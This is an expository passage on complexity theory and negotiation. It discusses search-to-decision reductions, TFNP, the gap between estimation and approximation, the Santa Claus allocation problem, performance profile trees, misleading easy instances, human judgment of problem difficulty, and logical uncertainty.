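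The companies can find a route the same way. For one truck with 20 stops, they ask the consultant for the value of the best route that starts with customer 1, then with customer 2, and so on until the answer equals the best value overall. They fix that first stop and ask about the next one. This takes at most $19+18+\dots+1=190$ questions, compared with 2.4 billion billion possible orders. They don't have to trust the consultant completely, because if the consultant overstated the best value, the questions will not lead to a plan that earns it.

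Some version of this works for every NP-complete problem. Fixing one choice often leaves a smaller instance of the same problem, and even when it doesn't, the agent can translate the instance into a logic formula. So a fast method for answering the yes-or-no question always gives a fast method for finding a solution.

A single value gives very little information about the plan, and knowing the figure of 120 does not answer any of the 190 questions. Being able to value every variant exactly, however, is nearly as good as having the plan. If A offers B a share of 120, B can learn a lot by asking what the best plan would earn if a particular truck had to start at a particular customer. If A can answer every question of that kind, it can soon work out the plan, but it may have no way to do so if it can value only the whole problem.

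### When a solution always exists

For some problems, the question of whether a solution exists is easy, or the answer is always yes, and finding one still seems hard.

By a theorem of Fermat's, if $n$ is an odd prime, then $2^{n-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$. For 1591, the number from the previous section, the remainder is 471, so 1591 is not prime. The calculation takes ten squarings and five doublings if we replace each result by its remainder, and it does not reveal the factors 37 and 43. A few composite numbers pass this test, but since 2002 mathematicians have had a polynomial-time test that is always right.

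Nobody has published a polynomial-time method for finding the factors on an ordinary computer. Shor's algorithm would do it on a large quantum computer, but nobody has built one. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) mentions that an Anthropic engineer used the model Claude to help factor a 270-digit number in September, by coordinating computing capacity rather than finding a new algorithm. In late November, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found a fast classical method, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation. The result later described in Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) is a quantum algorithm for a different kind of problem, involving lattices.

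Factoring is consistent with the lesson about variants. Suppose an agent could ask whether 1591 has a factor, other than 1, below any number it chooses. The smallest such factor is at most 39, because $40^2$ is more than 1591. Asking about 20, 30, 35, 37 and 38 gives "no" four times and then "yes", so the smallest factor is 37. For a 600-digit number, about a thousand questions would be enough. A primality test shows only whether a number has any factor other than 1 and itself.

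A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the others. Nash proved that every finite game has one if players may choose at random among their moves. No one knows a polynomial-time method for finding one, even with two players. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a stated amount. A negotiator can therefore know that a stable outcome exists without knowing how to reach it or what they would get from it.

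Local improvement is another example. A's software keeps swapping stops as long as this improves the route. There are finitely many routes and each swap raises the value, so the swaps must end at a route that no swap improves. But reaching such a route can take an astronomical number of swaps. *Separation between Estimation and Approximation* (Feige and Jozeph, 2014) cites a similar problem, in which points in a network are divided into two groups so that moving any single point to the other group does not strengthen the links between the groups.

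Factoring, equilibria and local optima belong to a class called *TFNP*, for "total function NP". Every instance of a TFNP problem has a solution, and a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Chomp probably does not qualify, since checking that a first move wins seems as hard as finding a winning one. No one has proved that any problem in TFNP is hard.

### Estimation and approximation

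A bargainer rarely needs an exact value. *On Estimation Algorithms vs Approximation Algorithms* (Feige, 2008) distinguishes two methods for getting close to the exact value. Both run in polynomial time, and both are defined using a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1.

- A method has *approximation ratio* $\rho$ if, on every instance $x$, it returns a solution worth at least $\rho\cdot\text{OPT}(x)$.
- A method has *estimation ratio* $\rho$ if, on every instance $x$, it returns a number $B$ with $\rho\cdot\text{OPT}(x)\le B\le\text{OPT}(x)$.

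Every approximation method is also an estimation method, since it can report the value of the solution it found, but an estimation method need not find a solution. Both ratios are guarantees for the worst case. A's plan is worth 60, which is half of 120, but A's software has a ratio of one half only if it does at least that well on every possible week's deliveries.

In Max-3-SAT, an agent can estimate the optimum well without searching. Suppose a formula has 800 clauses, each with three different variables. If the agent sets every variable by tossing a coin, each clause fails with probability 1/8, because all three of its parts must be false. On average, 700 clauses hold. Some setting must do at least as well as the average, so the optimum is between 700 and 800. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing an approximation ratio better than 7/8 is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete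 problems, even when the agent only has to estimate the optimum.

An agent can also find a setting that satisfies at least 700 clauses. It uses the procedure from the start of this section, but with averages instead of best values. With $x$ set to true, a clause containing $x$ certainly holds, a clause containing $\lnot x$ holds three times in four, and the other clauses still hold seven times in eight. The agent adds these up to get the average for $x$ true, then does the same for $x$ false. The two averages have a mean of 700, so at least one is 700 or more. The agent sets $x$ to the value that gives that average and moves on to the next variable. When every variable has a value, the average is the number of clauses satisfied.

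Someone who is offered a share of this project can safely count on 700. Averages over random solutions are often a good basis for a deal, because they tend to be easy to compute for variants of the problem too.

The estimate of 700 to 800 uses only the number of clauses. Feige, in *Approximation Thresholds for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, found this pattern across a range of hard problems. Each has a core version for which simple counts give the best bounds any polynomial-time method can guarantee, unless P equals NP. For these versions, a negotiator who has studied the instance for weeks may have no better guarantee than one who has only counted its parts.

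### A value that an agent can compute but not earn

In Max-3-SAT, the two ratios are the same, but in other problems they can differ. Feige and Jozeph proved that for any two numbers $\alpha<\beta$ between 0 and 1, some optimisation problem has an estimation ratio of $\beta$ and an approximation ratio of only $\alpha$, and no polynomial-time method can do noticeably better on either. The limit on estimation assumes that P and NP differ, and the limit on approximation assumes that some problem in TFNP has no polynomial-time method.

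One construction combines a Max-3-SAT formula with an instance of a TFNP problem, such as a large number to factor. The payoff is the number of satisfied clauses, doubled if the agent also supplies the factors. With 800 clauses, the best assignment of variables satisfies between 700 and 800. Every number has a factorisation, so the best possible payoff is between 1,400 and 1,600, which is an estimation ratio of 7/8. An agent that can't factor the number can guarantee itself 700 but can never earn more than 800. Its guarantee is 700 out of a possible 1,600, or 7/16.

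Suppose a promoter offers an investor 30 per cent of the proceeds for 300. The estimate correctly shows that the best solution would make this share worth at least 420, but the share will never pay more than 240 unless somebody can factor the number. In the terms of the first section, the theoretical value is at least 1,400, and the attainable value is at most 800.

The theorem needs its assumption about TFNP. Suppose a fast method estimates the optimum of some problem and returns a figure $B$ that is never too high. Then a solution worth at least $B$ always exists, and a computer can check a proposed one quickly, so the task of finding one is in TFNP. If every problem in TFNP had a fast method, the agent could always find a solution worth at least $B$, and there would be no gap between the value it can estimate and the value it can achieve.

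Feige and Jozeph designed their problem for the proof and admit that it is somewhat artificial. For many natural problems, including Max-3-SAT, the gap provably does not occur. But their theorem has a consequence for linear programming, one of the most common ways of estimating a value in practice.

A linear program maximises a sum of variables, each multiplied by a constant, subject to constraints of the same form. Computers can solve such programs in polynomial time if the variables may be fractions. A delivery plan needs whole numbers, since a truck either visits a customer or doesn't, and this requirement makes the problem NP-hard. Planners therefore often solve a *relaxation*, which allows fractions. Its value is never below the true optimum, because every real plan is also allowed in the relaxation. The *integrality gap* measures how far apart the two values can be in the worst case,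 and once a bound on it is proved, the relaxation gives an estimate of the true optimum. To get a plan, the planner still has to round the fractions to whole numbers without losing too much value.

Feige and Jozeph showed that, under the same assumption, no efficient rounding method can always match the integrality gap. In their most extreme example, the program describes an electronic circuit that checks proposed solutions to a TFNP problem. Each wire is a variable that should be 0 or 1, and the program's value is 1 if the circuit accepts and 0 if it does not. A solution always exists, so the true optimum is 1. The relaxation also has value 1, but this value can be reached by setting every wire except the output to one half, which satisfies the constraints for any circuit. The planner therefore knows the optimal value but has learned nothing about the solution, and the only whole-number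 plan it can be sure of finding is worth 0.

A relaxation is good evidence about a proposal's theoretical value if someone has proved a bound on the integrality gap. For it to be evidence about the attainable value, there must also be a rounding method with a guarantee.

### Approximate values of variants

An agent with a method for computing the exact value of a problem's variants can use it to find a solution. The main finding of Golovnev and colleagues is that a method whose values are slightly wrong may not help.

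In the model of Golovnev and colleagues, an agent wants a solution with the lowest possible cost. It can name a set of solutions and get an estimate of the lowest cost in that set, which is at most a factor $\gamma$ too high. The agent can split the solutions in half, keep the half with the lower estimate, and repeat. Each step can raise the lowest remaining cost by a factor of up to $\gamma$. If estimates are up to 10 per cent too high, 20 steps can lead to a solution that costs $1.1^{20}\approx 6.7$ times the minimum. Splitting the solutions into more sets at each step reduces the number of steps, but they proved that in general no other method does much better with the same number of estimates.

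In Max-3-SAT, an agent that can ask for the exact values of partly filled-in formulas finds an optimal setting of the $n$ variables in $n+1$ questions. If the values can be off by even 1 per cent, then on some formulas an agent that relies on them needs a number of questions exponential in $n$ to do noticeably better than tossing coins. In the travelling salesman problem, an agent that relies on estimates accurate to within a fixed percentage can end up with a tour that is longer than the shortest one by a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of stops.

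The proofs use instances on which the valuer's answers are predictable. In the travelling salesman problem, a coin toss decides whether each leg between two stops is cheap or very expensive. The agent proposes the start of a tour and asks what the best tour with that start would cost. About half the legs in a long start will be expensive, and the tour can nearly always be finished with cheap legs. The cost therefore depends mostly on how long the start is, and a valuer that is allowed some error can give the same answer for every start of the same length. The agent could have written those answers down in advance, so it learns nothing from them about which legs are cheap.

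This result applies only to an agent that sees the estimates and never the map, whereas real companies have the map. Golovnev and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but explain that an agent with the full instance could ignore the estimates and do any computation it liked, so a similar result for it would require a proof that the underlying problem is hard. When the estimation problem is itself NP-complete, the agent can also get around the obstacle by turning exact questions about a logic formula into estimation questions, which lets it use the exact procedure. But the translated instances may be far larger than the original and look nothing like it, so a consultant who is good at valuing real delivery weeks would probably be useless on them.

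A reliable estimate within 10 per cent would still be useful to B, which would then know that the best joint plan is worth at least 108, well above the 70 that the companies earn separately. But even if the consultant could value every variant as accurately, A might not be able to use those values to find the plan.

### Dividing gifts fairly

The best-known natural problem with a gap between estimation and approximation is restricted max-min fair allocation, also called the Santa Claus problem. Santa Claus has toys, each with a fixed value, and each child wants only some of them. He wants to distribute them so that the worst-off child gets as much value as possible. The problem could equally be about laboratories that share instruments.

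Suppose there are four children and six toys. Ann and Ben both want a train worth 2, and Carl and Dora both want a doll's house worth 2. Each child also wants two small toys worth 1 each: Ann the ball and the kite, Ben the drum and the top, Carl the ball and the drum, and Dora the kite and the top. If children could own fractions of toys, each could have half of the train or the doll's house and half of both small toys, for a total of 2. This is impossible with whole toys. One of Ann and Ben misses the train, and one of Carl and Dora misses the doll's house. Whichever two children miss out, they want one small toy in common, so one of them gets a value of at most 1.

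In 2006, Nikhil Bansal and Maxim Sviridenko proposed a relaxation that generalises this calculation, the *configuration LP*. For each child, it lists every bundle of toys worth at least a target $T$ to that child. Each child takes fractions of the bundles on their list that add up to one, and no toy may be used more than once in total. The largest target that allows such a division, $T^*$, is never below the true optimum, and a computer can approximate it to any accuracy in polynomial time. In the example, $T^*$ is 2 and the optimum is 1.

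Bansal and Sviridenko had a bound on the gap between the two that grew very slowly with the number of children. Feige proved in 2008, in *On Allocations that Maximize Fairness*, that the gap is at most a constant factor however many children there are. Anyone could therefore estimate the optimum within a constant factor, but the proof gave no efficient way to find the allocation. It relied on the Lovász local lemma, which says that if many bad events are each unlikely, and each depends on only a few others, there is a nonzero chance that none of them happens. A good allocation therefore exists, but the chance can be so small that picking allocations at random would practically never produce one.

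This form of the gap lasted about two years. In 2010 Bernhard Haeupler, Barna Saha and Aravind Srinivasan, in *New Constructive Aspects of the Lovasz Local Lemma*, turned many existence proofs of this type into algorithms, including Feige's. The result was the first polynomial-time method with a constant guarantee, though the constant was enormous. Meanwhile Arash Asadpour, Feige and Amin Saberi had used a different approach to improve the estimate to within a factor of 4, and no efficient method for finding a solution matched that factor until 2019.

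Their proof is a search that always ends. To give toys to a child who has none, it looks for a suitable bundle. If other children hold toys from that bundle, it looks for replacement bundles for them, and so on until a chain of exchanges works. Nobody could show that this takes a polynomial number of steps. Cheng and Mao (2019), in *Restricted Max-Min Allocation*, changed the search so that it looks for bundles slightly larger than necessary and waits until it can make many exchanges at once. This makes the running time polynomial but weakens the guarantee from 4 to $4+\delta$, where $\delta$ can be as small as one likes.

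The same paper improved the estimate to 3.808, which reopened the gap. The table gives the best proved factors at several dates, omitting arbitrarily small margins such as $\delta$. A factor of 4 corresponds to a ratio of 1/4 in the definitions above.

| Year | Estimating the value | Finding an allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 4 | a very large constant |
| 2015 | 4 | 12.33 |
| 2018 | 3.833 | 6 |
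| 2019 | 3.808 | 4 |
| 2022 | 3.534 | 4 |
| 2026 | 3.4 | 4 |

The 2022 figure comes from Penny Haxell and Tibor Szabó's *Improved Integrality Gap in Max-Min Allocation*, and the latest from Boehmer and Huang's *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus* (2026). Both papers treat the task as choosing one bundle for each child so that no two bundles overlap, and use a theorem that guarantees such a choice whenever every group of children satisfies a certain topological condition. The proofs show that every group satisfies it, but they don't give an efficient way to make the choice. The factors for estimating the value and for finding an allocation could both still improve, since the only known barrier is that achieving a factor below 2 is NP-hard, even for estimation.

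This gap could affect laboratories negotiating over shared instruments. Suppose the configuration LP gives 34 hours of useful instrument time a week, and each laboratory has 9 hours if it stays out. Boehmer and Huang's theorem guarantees an allocation that gives every laboratory at least $34/3.4=10$ hours, so an agreement that benefits all of them exists. No known efficient method is sure to find one, since Cheng and Mao's method guarantees only about $34/4=8.5$ hours. It might well do better than its guarantee on these instruments, and running it before signing an agreement would take little computing time.

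If the same instrument can be worth different amounts to different laboratories, the configuration LP estimates the optimum much less accurately. Its value can exceed the optimum by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of participants.

In that case, part of a solution can help more than an estimate of the value. *Trusted Advice for Scheduling on Unrelated Machines* (2026) considers a hint that shows where the large items go in some best allocation but doesn't give the optimal value. If a large item is one worth at least a tenth of that value to the participant who receives it, the hint is enough to find an allocation in which everybody gets at least 90 per cent of the optimum. The method fixes the large items, solves an ordinary linear program for the rest, and loses at most one small item per participant in rounding. If nearly all the items are large, though, the hint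 is nearly the whole allocation.

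## Judging a hard problem by heuristics and by easier instances

The attainable value of 85 assumes that a plan worth 110 and a plan worth 60 are equally likely. To replace that assumption with real odds, company A needs a record of how its software performed in other weeks, and it must decide how well those weeks predict this one.

### Performance profiles

A's stop-swapping software is an *anytime algorithm*, meaning it always has a legal plan ready and improves that plan the longer it runs. Most of the improvement usually comes early. A *performance profile* records how good a method's solutions tend to be after each amount of computing time, and A can compile one by saving the results of past runs.

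The simplest profile is a curve of average solution quality over time. A's curve might reach 85 by Monday, which is right on average but leaves out whatever A learns over the weekend. Larson and Sandholm (2000), in *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, proposed a *performance profile tree*, which records different histories separately. Each node is a solution quality that some past run reached after a given number of steps. Each edge is labeled with the fraction of runs at one node that went on to the next.

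Suppose A has logged 100 runs on similar problems. By Saturday night, 40 of them had a plan worth 80, and all 40 reached 110 by Monday. The other 60 had a plan worth only 50 on Saturday night, and of these, 10 reached 110 and 50 ended at 60. If the current run is at node $n$, its expected final value is

$$\sum_{n'} P_n(n')\,V(n'),$$

where $n'$ ranges over the nodes that the run could reach by the deadline, $V(n')$ is the value of the plan at $n'$, and $P_n(n')$ is the product of the fractions along the path from $n$ to $n'$. On Friday evening this gives

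$$0.4\cdot 110+0.6\cdot\tfrac16\cdot 110+0.6\cdot\tfrac56\cdot 60=85.$$

On Saturday night A can replace the forecast of 85 with a better one. If its plan is worth 80 by then, the forecast is 110. If the plan is worth 50, the forecast is about 68, which is less than the 70 that the companies earn separately. The attainable value of the proposal has changed even though the deliveries are the same.

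Larson and Sandholm (2004), in *Using performance profile trees to improve deliberation control*, show part of a real tree built from 10,000 runs of a program that schedules 100 jobs on one machine. Solution quality is measured by a penalty for late jobs, so lower is better. They rounded the penalties to the nearest 5,000 or so and grouped the computing into steps of 150 iterations. Among runs with a penalty of 40,000, the next step lowered it to 20,000 in 5 per cent of cases, to 30,000 in 37 per cent and to 35,000 in 53 per cent, and left it unchanged in 5 per cent. The expected penalty after that step is 32,650, and two more steps lower it only to about 31,330.

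The same tree shows why the path matters. Among runs at 30,000 after two steps, 17 per cent of those already there after the first step improved to 25,000 in the third, while none of those that had just come down from 35,000 improved any further. A forecast based only on the current penalty would be the same for both groups. The finding that none improved is somewhat doubtful, though, because multiplying the fractions along that branch gives at most about 20 of the 10,000 runs.

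If computing costs money, the tree also helps an agent decide when to stop. Suppose each further step costs as much as 750 points of penalty, and a run stands at 30,000 after one step. The next step has a 14 per cent chance of saving 5,000, worth 700 on average, which is less than the step costs. If the run stays at 30,000, the step after that has a 17 per cent chance of saving 5,000, worth 850 on average, which is more than it costs. An agent prepared to take both steps can expect a total of 29,964, including the cost of computing, which is 36 points better than stopping. An agent that looked only one step ahead would stop and miss this small gain.

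### How many past runs a tree needs

With $m$ levels of quality and $T$ steps, there are up to $m^T$ possible runs. Larson and Sandholm's routing experiment had 551 levels and 1,943 steps, so the full tree would have had about $551^{1943}$ paths. They stored only the paths that some run had taken, which kept the tree to fewer than two million edges. This made the tree small enough to store, but a branch that contains a single run still gives little statistical evidence, because it shows only what happened once.

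Coarser trees need less data. With 10 levels of solution quality and 10 time steps, there are 10 billion sequences, but only 92,378 can occur because an anytime algorithm's best solution never gets worse. A company that plans one week at a time collects 52 runs a year, so it will have to use a very coarse tree or generate practice instances from its old orders.

Larson and Sandholm made up theirs. They took 300 real deliveries from a dispatch centre with 15 trucks, set 90 aside for testing, and drew 60 at a time from the remaining 210 to make 1,000 training instances. They then compared three kinds of profile on 500 test instances: the average curve, a table that forecasts from the current quality alone, and the tree. A score of 1 means that the program stopped at the moment that was best in hindsight. They repeated the comparison with 10,000 training and 5,000 test instances of the scheduling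 problem. These are the lowest scores over a wide range of computing costs:

| Profile | Routing | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Average curve | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Table of current quality | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Tree | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The table did so badly because it could not distinguish stalled runs from runs that were still improving, so the program kept computing when it was no longer useful. With as few as 50 training instances, all three did worse but kept the same order. Adding other features of a plan, such as how evenly it loads the trucks, helped slightly. At one computing cost, it raised the result from 94 to 97 per cent of the best possible.

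These scores measure the quality of decisions about when to stop, not the accuracy of forecasts of value, so they don't show how far off A's figure of 85 might be. The test deliveries also came from the same centre as the training deliveries, which is about the most favourable test possible.

A tree can also mix up two kinds of uncertainty. Past runs may differ because some weeks are harder than others, or because the software made lucky random swaps. In a later version of the tree, Larson and Sandholm gave the algorithm's random choices nodes of their own. The difference matters to A if it can rent a second computer. If luck alone decides between 110 and 60, two independent runs give A the better plan three times out of four, and the attainable value rises from 85 to 97.5. If the week's deliveries decide it, the second run adds nothing. A can find out which is closer to the truth by running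 its software several times on the same old week. (The other company can use such a tree too, to guess what A has found, which matters once the bargaining becomes strategic.)

### A guarantee or a track record

A proven approximation ratio requires no past runs and applies even to new kinds of instance. Suppose A's software were proven to always find at least half the optimal value. The guarantee would then be 60, and a company that trusted only guarantees would reject the proposal, even though the past runs average 85.

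The *knapsack problem* shows why guarantees can be so loose. The task is to choose items, each with a value and a weight, to maximize total value within a weight limit. A *greedy* rule adds items in order of value per kilogram, highest first, until one does not fit. The packed items and the one that did not fit are together worth at least as much as the best legal selection, because they use up the whole weight limit with the items that have the most value per kilogram. So if every item fits on its own, either the packed items or the item that did not fit must be worth at least half the optimum, and an agent that takes the better of the two has a ratio of one half.

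The greedy rule does badly when the limit is 100 kilograms and the choices are one item of 51 kilograms worth 52 and two items of 50 kilograms worth 50 each. It packs the 51-kilogram item, which leaves no room for another, so the total value is 52. Packing the other two items instead would give the best possible total, 100. Such cases are unusual unless someone constructs them, but the guarantee has to cover them.

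A track record gives a sharper estimate because it leaves out cases that haven't come up, but those cases could still occur. Suppose none of A's last 50 weekly runs ended below 60. The chance of a result below 60 next week could still be nearly 6 per cent, since at that rate about one company in 20 would go 50 weeks without such a result. Even this calculation assumes that next week resembles the previous 50.

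Once the software has finished, A may be able to do better than either. If a relaxation shows that no joint plan can earn more than 125, and the software has found one worth 110, that plan is within 12 per cent of the best. This bound applies to this week's deliveries and doesn't depend on a general theorem about the software. But A gets it only after doing the computation, which may be too late for the negotiation.

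### When easier instances mislead

An agent that judges a hard instance by its success on easier ones assumes that the hard and easy instances come from the same source, that difficulty grows smoothly with size, and that nobody chose the hard instance to mislead it.

A program could solve a million instances from one source without error and still fail on a small instance from another. In one version of the knapsack problem, the task is to pick numbers from a list that add up to a given sum. This is NP-complete in general, but *A simple and efficient attack on the Merkle-Hellman knapsack cryptosystem* describes a family of lists for which it is easy. In these *super-increasing* lists, each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones, as in 2, 3, 7, 14, 30. To make 40, a solver starts from the largest number and takes each one that still fits, so it takes 30, skips 14, then takes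 7 and 3. On super-increasing lists, this method always finds an answer if one exists. With the list 5, 6, 10 and the sum 11, it takes 10 and gets stuck, even though 5 and 6 add up to 11.

Each delivery company's past runs cover only its own customers, but the joint problem includes the other company's customers too. If A serves a city and B serves scattered villages, A's record on city routes may be a poor guide to the joint problem.

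Difficulty can also jump. In a random 3-SAT formula it depends heavily on the number of clauses per variable. A random setting satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with 100 variables and 300 clauses has on average

$$2^{100}\left(\tfrac78\right)^{300}\approx 5\times 10^{12}$$

satisfying settings, and a solver usually comes across one quickly. With 600 clauses the average is about 0.00002, so almost no formula can be satisfied, and solvers tend to run into contradictions early. In between, at around 4.27 clauses per variable in large formulas, the share of formulas that have a solution drops steeply from nearly all to nearly none. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, explain that algorithms on average need the most time near this threshold, and that the travelling salesman and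 knapsack problems have similar thresholds.

Someone who had timed a solver only on formulas with 100, 200 and 300 clauses would find them all easy and could badly underestimate the time for 430. Delivery weeks may well behave the same way. If the trucks are half empty, nearly any plan fits, and if there are twice as many parcels as the trucks can carry, none does. The hard weeks are likely to be those when the parcels only just fit, and companies that pool to use fewer trucks are moving towards them. The peak in solving time is an average over random formulas, though, so a particular formula near the threshold can still be easy. In Chomp, someone who had studied only three-row boards would expect a single winning opening, but the $10\times42$ board has three.

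The most serious failure occurs when another party picks the instance. Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak, Markus Brunnermeier and Rong Ge showed this in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2010). In their model, a bank sells derivatives, and each derivative's payout depends on how a pool of loans performs. A loan can belong to several pools. Only the bank knows which of its loans are bad.

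To illustrate what the bank can gain, suppose each pool holds 100 loans. An ordinary loan defaults with probability one half, independently of the others, and a bad loan always defaults. A derivative pays only if at most 60 loans in its pool default. It fails to pay about 3 per cent of the time if there are 2 bad loans in the pool, but about 46 per cent of the time if there are 20. The bank can therefore do a lot of damage by concentrating its bad loans in a few pools, while the rest look like random mixtures.

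This leaves a trace, because a small group of derivatives will share a small group of loans unusually often. A buyer with unlimited computing power could look for such a group and refuse to buy. But for suitable sizes, finding it is a version of the *planted dense subgraph* problem, for which nobody knows an efficient method, and the argument assumes that none exists. A buyer with an excellent record from testing many honestly mixed pools would still overpay.

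The bank's advantage depends on choosing which loans go in each pool. If a public lottery assigned the loans, the bank could not concentrate the bad ones. Similarly, if delivery company B offers a few of its past weeks for company A to test its software on, A should ask to draw the weeks at random. Easy problems can also be made to look hard. The Merkle–Hellman cryptosystem disguised easy, super-increasing lists as ordinary, hard-looking ones, but attackers learned how to undo the disguise.

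### How well people judge hard problems

Negotiators often have no log of past runs and rely on their own sense of the problem. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight knapsack problems, with two attempts at each and up to four minutes per attempt. Participants earned more the closer they came to the optimal value. They found the best selection in 37.4 per cent of attempts, but on average they reached 97.4 per cent of its value. Filling the knapsack at random would have given 85.3 per cent.

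Success rates ranged from 3 per cent on the hardest problem to 74 per cent on the easiest. The average value reached ranged only from 95.8 to 99.0 per cent, and it tended to be slightly higher on the problems that fewer people solved. In this experiment, it would therefore have been easy to predict roughly what value people would reach, even though it would have been hard to predict who would find the optimum. That predictability helps someone who is paid by value, although these were small problems on which even random choices did quite well.

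Participants tended to start with the items that had the highest value for their weight, as the greedy rule does. Their average gains soon fell to zero, and they spent most of their time searching without improving their solutions. An average performance profile would have shown them when to stop.

Of the participants who found the best selection at the first attempt, 31.2 per cent missed it at the second. Murawski and Bossaerts infer that participants mostly did not realise they had found it. But more than two thirds did find it again, so the figure supports only the weaker claim that many either didn't know they had found it or couldn't remember it.

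The difficulty measure that best predicted success was the number of items a solver must choose by trial and error before the greedy rule can correctly fill in the rest. Computing this number requires the solution, so it is useful only for explaining difficulty afterwards. Franco and colleagues tested a measure that can be computed in advance, which is how close an instance is to the threshold between having a solution and having none. They gave people yes-or-no versions of 3-SAT with 5 variables, the travelling salesman problem with 20 cities and the knapsack problem with 6 items. Average accuracy was 87, 85 and 83 per cent respectively. Near the threshold, the odds of a correct answer were lower by a factor of about five for 3-SAT, eight for the travelling salesman problem and four for the knapsack problem.

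The number of clauses in a 3-SAT formula had no clear effect on accuracy once the threshold was taken into account, though people took longer over formulas with more clauses. Size did affect performance in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, a 2025 study in which people had to find a path through all the gems on a grid. Their performance depended on both the size of the map and the number of moves ahead they needed to plan, a number they were not told.

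Practice did little to improve accuracy, which stayed level over 64 or 72 problems in Franco and colleagues' experiments. *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* reports a later knapsack experiment in which accuracy averaged 78 per cent and rose only slightly, if at all. People who have worked through dozens of instances may therefore be better at judging their own accuracy without having become more accurate.

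Psychologists have also asked people to judge at a glance whether a puzzle has a solution. One common type gives three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and asks for a fourth that goes with each ("apple"). Salvi, Mielicki and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Meta-Reasoning Propositional Confidence in Conspiratorial Beliefs and Socio-Cognitive Polarization*, reanalysed data from 100 people who had rated their chances of solving 12 such puzzles before trying them. Six had no solution, which the participants didn't know. The average rating was 5.25 out of 10 for the solvable puzzles and 4.45 for the impossible ones, so people had some sense of the difference. But they solved only 41 per cent of the solvable puzzles, and a person's ratings were almost unrelated to how many that person solved (a correlation of 0.08).

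People's first impressions of whether a problem is solvable rest partly on cues that have nothing to do with the solution. In *Initial judgment of solvability* (2023), the experimenters told some participants that a third of the puzzles were solvable and others that two thirds were, though the true share was always half. Participants' quick judgments shifted towards the share they had been told. They were also more likely to call a puzzle solvable if its words were common or its shapes were easy to name. Common words make the word puzzles harder, because they have more associations to search through. The same paper describes a 2019 experiment with visual pattern puzzles, in which people spent more time on puzzles they had first judged solvable, whether or not those puzzles could be solved.

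The way a proposal is presented could similarly affect how well an agent judges it. Sidi, Morsanyi and Ackerman (2026), in *Math Anxiety and Metacognition*, gave people 18 puzzles based on Sudoku, three of them impossible. People who were anxious about mathematics did worse and were more overconfident. A second experiment, with different participants, replaced the digits with letters but kept the logic the same. In that experiment, anxiety about mathematics no longer predicted overconfidence.

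If neither a record nor a first impression is reliable, an agent can still learn how difficult a problem is by working on it. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models a researcher who can keep thinking of new approaches, any of which may be a dead end. If the researcher knows how difficult the problem is, the best strategy is to put a fixed amount of effort into each approach, then drop it and try the next. If the difficulty is unknown, the best strategy has a different structure, because a failed attempt is evidence about the problem's difficulty as well as about the approach.

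A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an approach has an even chance of being sound, and a sound approach succeeds on any given day with probability $q$. After three days without success, the probability that it is sound is

$$\frac{(1-q)^3}{(1-q)^3+1}.$$

This is 11 per cent on an easy problem with $q=0.5$ and 42 per cent on a hard one with $q=0.1$. So if several approaches fail and the researcher comes to think the problem is hard, an approach abandoned on the first day may be worth another try. If their software has stalled by Saturday night, A's planners have a similar choice between letting it run and spending Sunday on a different method.

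## Rational valuation before the answer has been computed

The attainable value of 85 is the average of two possible results, a plan worth 110 and a plan worth 60. But the result may not involve real chance, because programs usually use a generator that calculates "random" swaps from a starting number. Once A has chosen that number, the deliveries and the number of steps, Monday's plan is already determined, just as the product of 43 and 37 is. A's planners are unsure of the plan only because nobody has done the calculation.

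*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about a fact that computation alone would settle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even.

### Why probability theory cannot be unsure of a digit

Under expected utility theory, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. This fails when the agent has not yet computed the answer, because the laws of probability require that if $X$ implies $Y$, then $Y$ is at least as probable as $X$. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a provable truth follows from anything. The agent must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the agent must be equally sure of that, so in neither case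 can it assign a probability of 10 per cent to the digit being a 7.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which an agent chooses between 0.6 for certain and the value of the $10^{100}$th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Under the standard theory, the agent should compute the digit and choose it if it is 1, but nobody can compute it. Most people would take the 0.6, because a digit they can't predict seems to be worth 0.5. Similarly, under the standard theory the output of A's software is worth either 110 or 60, never 85.

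The usual defence of these laws is the *Dutch book* argument of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, which holds that beliefs are irrational if they lead an agent to accept bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the digit is a 7, and so pays 9 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is. If the digit is a 3, the ticket is worthless in every logically possible world, so the planner is certain to lose the 9 cents. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this standard is far too strong, since a bookmaker can profit from such a bet just by knowing a logical fact that the customer doesn't know.

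### Good, Savage and Hacking

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed weaker conditions for reasoners with limited powers. In later work on computer chess, he used the term *dynamic probability* for a probability that changes through thinking alone. For example, a player's confidence in a win may rise from 50 to 80 per cent after ten minutes of analysis, although the position has not changed.

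Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, raised the pi example in 1967. The theory requires someone who bets on a remote digit of pi to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wanted the theory extended to account for the cost of thinking.

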